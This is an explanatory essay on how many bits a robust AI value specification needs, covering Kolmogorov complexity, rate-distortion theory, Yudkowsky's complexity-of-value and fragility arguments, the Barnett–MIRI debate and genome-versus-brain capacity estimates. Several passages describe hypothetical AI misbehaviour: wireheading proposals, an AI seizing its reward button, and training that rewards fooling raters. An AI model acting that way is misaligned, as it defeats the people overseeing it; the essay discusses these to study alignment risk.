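# How many bits does a robust value specification need?

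## What it means to count the bits in a value specification

A value specification is whatever reaches an agent from outside and determines what it will pursue or avoid. An animal receives much of its specification in its genome. A board-game program receives a reward function, which turns the outcome of play into a number, the reward, that the program is trained to increase. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, receive graded examples and written documents from their developers. A computer can store any of these as a string of zeros and ones, so one can ask how long the string must be for the agent to behave acceptably in situations nobody foresaw. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states, in mathematical terms explained below, the well-known view that no short string is enough. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what one counts and on which agent receives the string.

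### Bits, decoders and descriptions

A bit is the amount of information that rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. If some possibilities are likelier than others, a bit rules out half of the total probability instead. Learning that an event of probability p has happened therefore yields log₂(1/p) bits, as *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains. Singling out one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for a coin toss, 5 bits for a character from a 32-character alphabet and 20 bits for one option in about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Messages can be shorter on average when the odds are uneven, because a code can give the most common options the shortest strings. Recording the colour of a marble takes 2 bits if four colours are equally common, but an average of only 1.75 bits if their probabilities are 1/2,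 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

This calculation ignores the content of the options. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source with only two possible messages conveys at most 1 bit, however complicated each message may be. If the messages are two long novels, 1 bit is enough to tell a receiver who owns both which one the sender means, but a receiver who owns neither needs the text itself.

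To measure the text itself one needs a decoder, the system that unpacks a message into the thing described. The description length of an object x is the length of the shortest message y from which a given decoder D rebuilds x, or in symbols:

L_D(x) = min { length(y) : D(y) = x }

An unzipping program is a decoder, and for present purposes so is a developing embryo, a learning brain or a language model reading its instructions. If D is a general-purpose computer, the description length becomes the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which a one-line loop can print. The program has to contain the number 10,000, which takes about 13 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the loop. But fewer than one in a thousand strings of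 any given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a program that prints x gives only an upper bound on K(x), equal to that program's length, because a shorter program may exist. K(x) also depends on the choice of programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the values for two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a compiler that translates one into the other. The constant becomes negligible as strings grow longer, but it may matter for a single object, and they call a bare statement that K of some object equals some number "not very meaningful".

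A value specification is a single object, and if it runs to a few thousand bits, a compiler may well be longer than the specification. A bit count for a genome and a bit count for a language model's instructions assume such different decoders that the difference between the two numbers has no obvious meaning, so each number needs to be stated with its decoder.

### What the receiver already holds

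Part of what makes decoders differ is what they know in advance. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when y comes free as an input. Write V for a set of values and M for everything the receiver already holds, and K(V|M) is what remains to be sent. The rest of the cost has moved elsewhere, as a simple inequality shows:

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V|M) + a constant

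If V is long and K(V|M) is short, then M must be long and must have been supplied beforehand. For language models, M comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller round of training that adjusts a pretrained model towards particular behaviour. According to a comment in the online discussion *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, human values take far fewer bits to specify given a snapshot of the Internet than from nothing, and the smaller figure is the relevant one for systems whose goals such data has already influenced.

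If a sender and a receiver share a numbered list of a million concepts that includes "elephant", the sender can specify that concept in 20 bits. If the receiver reads English but doesn't know what an elephant is, the sender has to describe one. A 3,000-character article at the usual 8 bits per character takes 24,000 bits, 1,200 times as many. Compression would reduce that severalfold, but the article would still leave out most of what a person learns from watching an elephant at a zoo for a minute. If the receiver doesn't know English, the sender also needs bits to specify the language.

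*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay, proposes that evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels, and that this is what makes human values learnable at all. One commenter cited supporting evidence from language models, where a single direction in the model's internal activity often governs whether it behaves well or badly across many subjects. Another replied that counting dimensions doesn't measure description length. A model probably has one direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The number works inside the model because the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it computes, already encode the concept.

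The first commenter then suggested a rough ceiling for the concept itself. A model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits each occupies 64 billion bits, and whatever concept of goodness it has must fit in those bits along with everything else it has learned. Both 16 bits and 64 billion bits can therefore be defensible figures for the same model. The 16 bits are the length of a pointer, a short message that picks out a concept the receiver has already learned, while 64 billion bits is a very loose upper bound on the size of that concept.

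The number of bits in a pointer doesn't measure whether the sender and receiver mean the same thing by it. If entry 613,402 on the receiver's list is labelled "fairness" but covers something slightly different from what the sender had in mind, the agent ends up with the wrong value even though all 20 bits arrive intact. Getting an agent to pursue a concept is also a separate task from picking the concept out, and the 20 bits cover only the second.

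### How much error to allow

Hardly anyone wants a perfect copy of anyone's values. Engineers call a description lossy if it tolerates some errors, and the rate-distortion function R(D) gives the smallest number of bits per item that keeps the average error at or below D. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, derives it for the simplest case, a long series of yes-or-no items in which the error is the share of wrong answers:

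R(D) = H(p) − H(D), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of items whose answer is yes. The formula holds when D is at most the share of the rarer answer, and R(D) is zero for larger D.

Suppose the items are verdicts on 1,000 actions, each as likely to be forbidden as allowed, with no pattern connecting them. An exact record takes 1,000 bits. If 1 percent of the verdicts may be wrong, about 919 bits suffice, falling to 531 at 10 percent and 189 at 25 percent. At 50 percent no bits are needed, because the receiver can toss a coin for each verdict. These are limits for long series, and shorter ones need more bits per item. Krishnamachari shows that a code handling two items at a time needs half a bit per item to hold errors to 25 percent, compared with the theoretical limit of 0.189. The question of how many bits are needed has no answer until someone states a tolerance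 for errors, which in this example can change the answer from 1,000 to zero.

If only one action in ten is forbidden, the formula gives about 469 bits for an exact record and zero bits for one with a tolerance of 10 percent, because a receiver that allows everything is already right nine times out of ten. All of its errors are forbidden actions that it permits. An average error rate is a poor measure for values unless grave mistakes weigh more than trivial ones. The theory allows such weighting, since the measure of error can be any non-negative function, but somebody has to supply the weights.

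Shannon's curve describes averages over a source and has a regular shape, in which each further increase in allowed error saves fewer bits than the one before. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* shows that the corresponding curve for an individual object can take a much wider range of shapes. A particular person's or culture's values are an individual object in this sense, so someone who knew how many bits it takes to describe them at two levels of accuracy could not safely guess the number for a third.

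A recent definition puts the tolerance and the receiver's knowledge into one quantity. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that plain Kolmogorov complexity suits machine learning badly, because it applies to one fixed string and demands exact reproduction, whereas a task covers endlessly many inputs and 90 percent accuracy may be good enough. They describe a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each answer. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score reaches δ:

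C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional version, C(T_δ|θ), gives the program free access to a model's weights θ. The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ|θ) is the information that the model contains about the task. For school mathematics, C(T_δ) at 90 percent accuracy is presumably very large, since the program must handle language, planning and calculation. Given a pretrained model, the remaining program can be small, sometimes only kilobytes long.

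The same definition can serve for values if the inputs are situations that call for a choice and the score records whether the choice was acceptable. An answer key provides the score for school mathematics, but much of the difficulty with values is deciding what counts as acceptable, and C(T_δ) assumes that decision has already been made.

### Drives, learned values and pointers

Two people can agree on a decoder and a tolerance and still give very different figures because they are counting different objects. One may be counting drives, the innate signals, such as hunger, pain and the taste of sugar, that make some states rewarding or aversive and so train later behaviour. In an artificial learner, the reward function plays this role. The other may be counting learned values, the things an agent comes to care about through drives and experience, such as a profession or a home town. *Computational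 anatomy of human values* (2023) locates human values mainly in a web of concepts shaped by culture and personal history, where primary rewards help to mark some concepts as good and others as bad. A third possible object is a pointer, which works only if the receiver has already done this learning.

A short set of drives can produce long learned values. Imagine a foraging animal with a single drive, a liking for sweetness, on an island with 1,000 species of plant. Each species is sweet or not with equal probability, independently of the rest. Once the animal has tasted them all it seeks out some and ignores the others, and a full list of its preferences takes 1,000 bits. All of those bits came from the island. Put the same animal on a second island and the same drive leads to a different list, equally long. If R stands for the reward, L for the learning procedure and E for experience, then

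K(V) ≤ K(R) + K(L) + K(E) + a constant

and in a rich environment E is much the largest term. The length of the reward function sets no limit on the length of the learned values, an objection that another commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* raised against inferring simple human values from simple reward signals in the brainstem.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that the reward in a board game can be as simple as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. That reward carries at most 1.58 bits per game. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing against itself, without human data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, but training produced large networks that play at a superhuman level. Those networks encode detailed evaluations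 of which positions are worth reaching. These positions are means to winning, and the goal of winning stayed as short to describe as it was at the start, so AlphaZero illustrates the growth of learned preferences better than a change in final goals.

A network such as AlphaZero has a short description by Kolmogorov's definition, because a program could contain the rules of the game, the training algorithm and the random seed, and run the training again. By that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues reject that conclusion and propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Similarly, a decoder with unlimited computing power might rebuild human values from the laws of physics and a few extra bits, but no embryo, brain or language model has that much power. Learned values therefore have a long description for any receiver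 that cannot rerun the history that produced them.

### Capacity is a ceiling

The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry. With R bits, a sender can distinguish at most 2ᴿ messages, so capacity sets an upper limit on how much information got through, but the actual amount may be lower. Pinkard and Waller compare a binary digit to a one-litre bottle, which may hold only half a litre of water. Similarly, a one-gigabyte memory stick has a capacity of 8 billion bits, but it carries only 1 bit of information if all it holds is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The information may also be about things other than values, as in a genome, which specifies livers and skin as well as drives.

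When an agent's values demonstrably came through a channel, the channel's capacity was enough bits for that decoder in that environment, but the actual requirement could be anywhere below that. To prove that at least k bits were necessary, one would have to show that the receiver started with 2ᵏ equally likely alternatives and had to single out one of them. A large capacity also doesn't guarantee success. A perfect telephone line can carry any number of bits without conveying a single instruction if the caller and listener share no language.

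### Robustness and transfer

A specification is robust if it still produces acceptable behaviour in situations absent from training and under strong optimisation, meaning an intensive search for whatever scores highest. Transfer occurs when learned behaviour or values carry over to tasks and settings that were not part of training. Developers now expect this, and Finzi and colleagues observe that modern systems have to work across tasks, domains and objectives that nobody specified at training time. Harmful habits can transfer too, and if an agent carries one into a new setting, its specification was not robust.

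A specification that meets the tolerance on average can still fail in new situations or under optimisation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues average their score over one fixed distribution of inputs, so it gives no assurance about a new situation, which may come from a different distribution. Optimisation can cause failures even when the distribution stays the same. Suppose a specification misjudges 1 percent of options. An agent that picks an option at random has a 1 percent chance of picking a misjudged one. An agent that searches a million options for the best score will find about 10,000 misjudged ones among them. If the specification overrates even one of those enough to put it above every good option, the agent will choose a bad option.

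## The argument that human values cannot be stated briefly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI, made the best-known case that no short value specification is enough. He calls this thesis complexity of value. On Arbital, he argues that if an AI system must be complete when its builders finish writing it and cannot consult people afterwards, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data. He is counting the data in the finished values, and he assumes the system knows nothing about human beings except what its builders put in.

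### Many values and no short principle

Yudkowsky's first premise is that people value many things for their own sake. His evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which runs from life, consciousness and health through truth, beauty, love and freedom to adventure and a good reputation. The list has only about 600 characters, or some 5,000 bits at 8 bits per character, and a reader who knows the words needs little more. He claims that nobody could write it as one page of computer code, because most of the terms have no simple definition that separates, say, the valuable kind of pleasure from the worthless kind.

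The second premise is that the items do not reduce to one another. Yudkowsky tests the claim that people want freedom only because it makes them happy by imagining a powerful agent that wants only happiness and asking whether it would choose freedom as the means. Such an agent would find something more effective, such as keeping a vast number of brains at maximum happiness, though a weak agent might choose freedom if a little more of it were all it could bring about.

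Even happiness needs a long definition. In another of his illustrations, a programmer tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI, which first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the programmer corrects it, the AI proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after a second correction, a person living in a simulation. The programmer then has to explain that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds a fact that the AI could not have derived from the earlier ones.

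Yudkowsky thinks it very unlikely that some elegant principle could generate all these facts, and cites Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure as an early failure. He also argues that few strings have a much shorter description, but that rarity concerns strings drawn at random. Human values came out of evolution and history, so it tells us little about them. Even a string that looks patternless can have a short description, as the first million digits of π do, since a short program prints them. Yudkowsky concedes that he has no general proof that every simple proposal must fail, but he does have a reason to put the burden of proof on anyone who offers such a proposal.

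Yudkowsky holds that finding out the truth has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit trees and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out how planets move. If values have no such core, an AI trained to behave well on three kinds of problem may behave badly on a fourth, even if its skills carry over.

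Yudkowsky's thesis is that any adequate direct specification of human values is long. He excludes two kinds of short specification from this claim. One is a small program that would rerun whole evolutionary histories until it produced a species like ours, which would take an unrealistic amount of computing and create and discard billions of thinking beings. The other is any instruction to work out what people value. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) recommends this second approach, which Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The AI would model how people decide and what they would want if they knew more.

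### What fragility adds

Fragility is a separate claim about what happens when part of the specification is missing or wrong. MIRI compares it to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of Yudkowsky's ten digits right doesn't reach someone who is 90 percent similar to him. Arbital gives the example of an AI that receives 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. If the missing bytes held the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result, the AI might produce none of the value instead of 95 percent of it.

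Showing that a description of human values is long doesn't show how well it would tolerate errors. A ten-digit telephone number holds only about 33 bits, and one wrong digit makes it useless. A photograph may hold millions of bits and remain recognisable with a tenth of its pixels scrambled. A long description of human values could be like either.

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* supports this argument with examples. A mind that had every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one ideal experience forever. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not whether those feelings corresponded to anything real, would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third mind might make real discoveries without anyone there to experience them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He also grants that many errors would do less harm: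 "Not every single blow will shatter all value".

In most of these examples, an entire dimension of value disappears. In MIRI's version of the first, an alien species has a much lower setting for boredom, which is still a large error. None of the examples shows what happens when every dimension is slightly wrong. They also assume an agent powerful enough to push the world to an extreme, because only such an agent can sacrifice everything its specification leaves out. A theorem about omitted features formalizes this mechanism under certain conditions.

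Fragility matters for learned specifications too. Yudkowsky points out that training examples may never include the situations in which part of the definition makes a difference. If 50 of the 1,000 bytes have no effect on the training examples, no learning procedure can recover those bytes from the examples.

### Estimates in bytes

Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI estimates the complexity of human values; the 1,000 bytes are only an illustration. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* gives a series of Fermi estimates, rough calculations meant only to find the right power of ten.

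| Basis of the estimate | Size | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes of humans and their crops | about 10 gigabytes | Enough computing to simulate whole societies |
| 100 thousand-page books on each of 100 subjects | 100 gigabytes to 1 terabyte | The ability to understand text |
| 20 such books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine | 100 megabytes to 1 gigabyte | Roughly human competence |
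| What parents have learned about raising children | about 100 megabytes | A good model of how people react |

The genome figure is an upper bound. Given the DNA of humans and of enough crops to feed them, some basic biochemistry and a few facts about the Earth, one could in principle simulate people and study what they value. Much of the DNA is probably irrelevant, which might lower the figure by a factor of ten or a hundred. The estimate of the computing required starts with a quantum computer that can simulate every atom in a human body at a reasonable speed, then scales this up to groups or entire societies, run for long enough to do research on them. Clever approximations might reduce the requirement by many orders of magnitude, but it would still be absurdly large. The bound also leaves out whatever history and culture contribute. It shows that the values people are born disposed to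 develop have a finite and fairly short description, but only for a decoder nobody can build, and Yudkowsky already excludes decoders that need unrealistic amounts of computing.

The other three rows give the practical range, about 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, or roughly a billion to ten trillion bits. The upper figure is for an imagined large library on everything from medicine to ecology that might help an AI avoid harming people. The lower figure is for what parents learn about raising a child. A handful of good books, perhaps 10 megabytes, can noticeably improve how someone raises a child, so everything parents learn may be ten times that, though the factor of ten is a guess. The zookeeping figure depends on a low standard of success, since zoo animals mostly survive and breed but don't live especially well. The argument for it is that people, unlike zoo animals, could tell a well-meaning keeper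 what was wrong.

This range measures a starting specification, enough for an AI that is still learning about human values to keep improving without doing something terrible first. A finished model in usable form might be "truly vast". The estimate is also a conditional description length, because it doesn't count the language model and copy of the Internet that it assumes the AI already has. The AI would then have many of the books, and the writer suggests sending a bibliography in place of most of them. If the AI had a catalogue of 100 million books, 27 bits would identify each title, and a list of 10,000 would take about 34 kilobytes, roughly one three-millionth of the 100 gigabytes of text. The range could therefore fall a long way without any change in the values described, although the AI would still have to understand the books and know what to do with them.

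### How much of it is essential

If a specification of this size is 99.9 percent correct, between 100 kilobytes and a gigabyte of it is wrong. The same essay argues that this need not be fatal. Every 0.1 percent error would be equally serious only if all the parts happened to be equally vital, or if each part depended on all the others. Neither is true in the fields closest to a science of looking after people. A doctor who believed that large doses of strychnine cure colds would kill patients, but most of a medical textbook covers less important matters, and teachers put the essentials first. Even an aircraft, in which many faults can kill, has parts whose failure is not deadly, such as the seats and the entertainment system.

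The writer then imagines that humans find the ruins of an extinct alien civilisation, including its libraries and online forums, and decide to bring the species back. The writer thinks humans could raise the first generation of children without being 99.99 percent aligned with alien ideas of good parenting, and puts the chance of a disaster, such as poisoning the first group, at under 10 percent. The foster parents could consult the aliens' books on childcare, and the children would soon be able to complain.

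This is a good argument against treating all errors alike, but it assumes foster parents who want to do better and respond to complaints. The writer acknowledges this, saying that the AI must have the fundamentals right, must be trying to learn, and must not remake society before its understanding has caught up. The writer also makes exceptions for systems working near an engineering limit and for contests with an intelligent adversary. Yudkowsky's examples are of that kind, with an agent pushing its specification as far as it will go. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how the agent behaves while its specification is incomplete. A specification that makes an agent cautious and correctable can leave more for the agent to learn later.

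### A lower bound on agreement

The Fermi estimates describe amounts that would probably be enough. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to prove how much is necessary. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M objectives. Each objective is a function fⱼ that gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different beliefs about which state they are in, send one another messages and revise their estimates. They have agreed when, for each objective and each pair of agents i and k,

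Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

In words, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible procedure must exchange at least

Ω( M N² log(1/ε) ) bits

where Ω means "at least some constant multiple of". Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Precision is cheap by comparison, because a tolerance ten times stricter adds only a fixed amount for each objective. With two agents, five objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the expression comes to about 133, before multiplying by the unknown constant. With ten agents and a thousand objectives it is about 664,000. The bound holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never mishear a message.

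Agents that start with different beliefs can need to exchange many more bits. For a broad class of procedures, in which no single bit changes anyone's view too sharply, the bound rises to M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)], where D is the number of states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. If that task involves thirty yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion. An earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), contrasts this with Scott Aaronson's result that two agents who share their starting beliefs can agree on one objective after a number of messages that doesn't depend on D.

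Agents with limited computing power also have trouble with rare dangers. Nayebi shows that if they learn about one another by drawing samples, they can need on the order of 1/ν samples to detect a difference of size ν in their beliefs, or about a million for a difference of one in a million. He infers that some rare and harmful states will always go unnoticed, and that oversight should focus on situations where mistakes would be worst. He concludes more broadly that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that people should first agree on a short list.

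The mathematics supports the advice about short lists better than it supports a claim about human values. The bound is a worst case. Some sets of objectives require that much communication, but Nayebi doesn't show that human values do. If a few principles generate most of what people care about, the objectives overlap, and an efficient exchange could use that overlap to communicate less. The N² factor comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree, whereas a value specification usually goes from a sender to a receiver. The definition of agreement also doesn't specify whose views must change, so it would be satisfied if the humans adopted the AI's opinion.

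Participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether pretraining avoids the bound. One argued that if a model can deduce almost all of human values from its pretraining text, people need to send it only a pointer afterwards, however long and fragile the values are. Another answered that a pointer is an index into a large space of possibilities, and that building the index means resolving the same ambiguities during pretraining, so the bits must still be supplied at some point. The first agreed but said that some bits are much easier to supply than others. Thirty trillion tokens (word fragments) come to about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store.

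Both are right about the part they address. The total doesn't shrink, but developers pay for pretraining anyway, and the pointer may add very little to it. Pretraining also gives a model something like shared starting beliefs with the people who wrote the text, which removes the large term in D. It helps less with N. For eight billion people, N² is 6.4 × 10¹⁹, so unless the hidden constant is very small, getting every pair of them to agree on a single objective would take more bits than the entire pretraining text contains. No choice of pointer can fix that, though few people would ask an AI system to bring about such agreement.

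### Knowing values and being moved by them

*Value is Complex and Fragile* has a story about a man in Oxford who asked a virtual assistant in India to find him a bicycle that he could buy that day. She sent him bicycles for sale all over the world, then expensive ones in Oxford, then children's ones, then adult ones that needed repair. A friend in Oxford would probably have got it right the first time from the same short request, because the friend would already have assumed what the assistant did not. The main reply to the complexity thesis is that it describes a receiver that has to be told everything, whereas a pretrained language model is much more like the friend.

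*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) developed that reply using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Barnett distinguished between understanding human values, having a usable function that rates outcomes as people would, and caring about what the function rates highly. He accepted that MIRI had never thought a very capable AI would find it hard to understand human values. But he argued that its researchers had seen getting such a function as a serious obstacle, partly because values are complex, and that GPT-4 had made much progress toward providing one. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. GPT-4 also generally did what users meant, unlike the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which MIRI's Nate Soares had used as a realistic picture of an AI following a badly specified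 goal. Barnett thought the complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn values because nobody can write them out.

If that is right, a very short program can point to human values by calling a language model and asking it what is good. A critic objected that a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers is just as short, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders of Barnett's argument replied that a stranger lacks context and is slow, while a language model can be built into the system whose decisions it judges.

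Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily. His thesis is about the complexity of what must get into the AI's preferences, not its predictions, and nobody has a reliable way to put anything into those preferences. Complexity makes an unreliable procedure more dangerous because more has to be transferred correctly. Barnett responded that a function an AI can be directed to maximise would turn a complex target into a simple one. Yudkowsky objected that any such function has to exist physically, for instance as a person pressing a button, and that an AI might learn to seize the button. Another participant asked what observation shows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't hold any, given that developers can steer how it behaves. Nobody in the exchange had a test that both sides accepted.

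Barnett and MIRI also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people make when asked. MIRI's thesis concerns idealised preferences, those that would survive long reflection. Soares replied to Barnett that an AI's ability to answer moral dilemmas as well as a person does not show which outcomes are safe to pursue without limit. He did think that pointing an AI at people's considered judgement was probably the right approach to choosing a target, but that most of the difficulty lay in getting an AI to aim at any chosen target.

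One version of the counter-reply is based on description length. As a model learns more about the world, the pointer to human values gets shorter, but so do the pointers to everything else the model might come to pursue. Training tends to settle on the simplest goal that fits the data, so the right goal's simplicity matters relative to that of its rivals. The pointers to "what is good for people" and "what people will rate as good" may be equally short, and if nothing fooled the raters during training, both goals fit the data equally well.

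## How much a genome can carry and how much a brain holds

Every person with human values began as a fertilised egg containing a genome, and biologists know the size of that genome quite precisely, so it is a firmer starting point than a guess about libraries. But a genome carries instructions for building the whole body as well as drives, and an adult brain's wiring holds languages, memories and skills as well as learned values. The genome's size is therefore only an upper limit on the information that specifies drives, and the brain's capacity is only an upper limit on the information in learned values.

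### The human genome in bits

DNA is a sequence of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, so each position can hold log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, so it can carry about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares this to about an hour of streaming video.

Much of this DNA may do little or nothing. Biologists estimate the useful share by comparing species. Harmless mutations accumulate over millions of years, while natural selection removes harmful ones, so the bases that have changed little are those that matter for survival and reproduction (Ponting 2023, *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*). Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) used the pattern of inserted and deleted bases to estimate that selection currently preserves 253 million bases (*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*).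 At 2 bits each, they could carry 506 million bits, or 63 megabytes.

Later work gives similar figures. A comparison of 240 mammals put the share at 10.7 percent, or about 660 million bits, although it could reliably identify fewer than 40 percent of the positions. In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied variation among living people, which can reveal selection too recent to show up across species. They infer that mutations are harmful at 7 to 9 percent of positions in noncoding DNA, the part that doesn't code for proteins. Mutations that alter a protein can occur at only about 30 million positions, which could carry 60 million bits. Most of the DNA that matters is therefore noncoding, and much of it controls when and where genes are active.

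Half a billion bits is a reasonable working figure for the functional part of the genome, but the only firm ceiling is the full 6.2 billion bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point out that preserved regions probably hold less than 2 bits per base, because other sequences would do the same job. For instance, three bases have 64 combinations, but these stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so they carry at most 4.4 bits about the protein instead of 6. But regions with no detectable selection could hold a considerable amount in total, even if each position contributes only a tiny fraction of a bit.

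### The wiring of the human brain

Zador's estimate for the brain assumes 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, a synapse being a junction through which one neuron signals to another. That makes 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a complete list takes

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 460 terabytes. Recording the strength of each synapse would add a few bits apiece. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, accounts for a similar amount by itself in the estimate that Koulakov gives in *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*. With 10¹⁰ neurons and 10⁴ synapses each, it also has 10¹⁴ synapses. Each takes 33 bits, for a total of roughly 400 terabytes.

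The gap between these numbers and the genome's capacity is called the genomic bottleneck. Zador and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) both put it at six orders of magnitude or more, while Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put it at five to six. Dividing 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits by the genome's 6.2 × 10⁹ gives a ratio of about 600,000, just under six orders. If only the half a billion preserved bits count, the ratio is about seven million.

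The brain figure is the length of a list of individual connections. The description length of the wiring could be much shorter, because the list makes no use of patterns. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, can describe a grid of any size in a few dozen bits. The list also records the order of each neuron's targets, which has no meaning, and leaving that out reduces Koulakov's 33 bits per synapse to about 21. Real brains have a good deal of further structure that could shorten the description. *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome* (2014) found that connections between human brain regions, which are dense locally and sparse over long distances, take less information to describe than those of less modular networks.

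### Worms, flies and the start of the bottleneck

Small animals have genomes large enough to specify their brain wiring in full. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, so a grid recording whether each neuron connects to each of the others takes about 302², or 90,000, bits. Its genome of about 100 million bases can carry 200 million bits, as Shuvaev and colleagues note, enough to store the grid more than two thousand times. The wiring is also largely the same across worms of an inbred strain. Zador concludes that a genome can in principle encode such a brain as a lookup table, though spare capacity doesn't prove that the worm's genome does so.

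The fruit fly is the most informative case because researchers have mapped its whole brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) traces 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in one adult female. A pair of neurons often shares several synapses. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin and colleagues) counts only pairs joined by at least five, which leaves 127,978 neurons and 2,613,129 connections. Naming the target of each connection takes 17 bits, for a total of about 44 million. Listing all 54.5 million synapses separately, as the human estimate does, takes about 930 million bits. The fly's genome has roughly 180 million bases and carries about 360 million bits, which is between the two totals.

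| Animal and method of counting | Wiring list (bits) | Genome capacity (bits) | Genome divided by wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, full grid | 9 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁸ | about 2,200 |
| Fly, connections of five or more synapses | 4.4 × 10⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁸ | about 8 |
| Fly, every synapse | 9.3 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁸ | about 0.4 |
| Human, every synapse | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁹ | about 1/600,000 |

By this arithmetic, a genome as large as ours, used only to list synapses, could cover about 340,000 neurons with 1,000 synapses each. The bottleneck therefore begins at about the size of a fly's brain, and any animal with a much larger brain has to inherit rules for wiring it.

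Zador suggests that this limit may be useful, because a small genome favours generic rules that carry over to new situations. For example, much the same wiring serves both vision and hearing. He notes that the genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. But this shows only that DNA can accumulate, and is little evidence of how much DNA selection can maintain. Experiments on artificial networks can test whether specifying a network with a small genome improves its behaviour in new settings.

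### How fast selection can add information

Evolution has had little time to shape recent human drives, which may further limit how much information they contain. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an informal version of this argument. If a couple has 16 children and the population stays constant, all but two must die or fail to reproduce. Going from 16 to two is 3 bits of selection. Yudkowsky estimates that mammals get around 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection.

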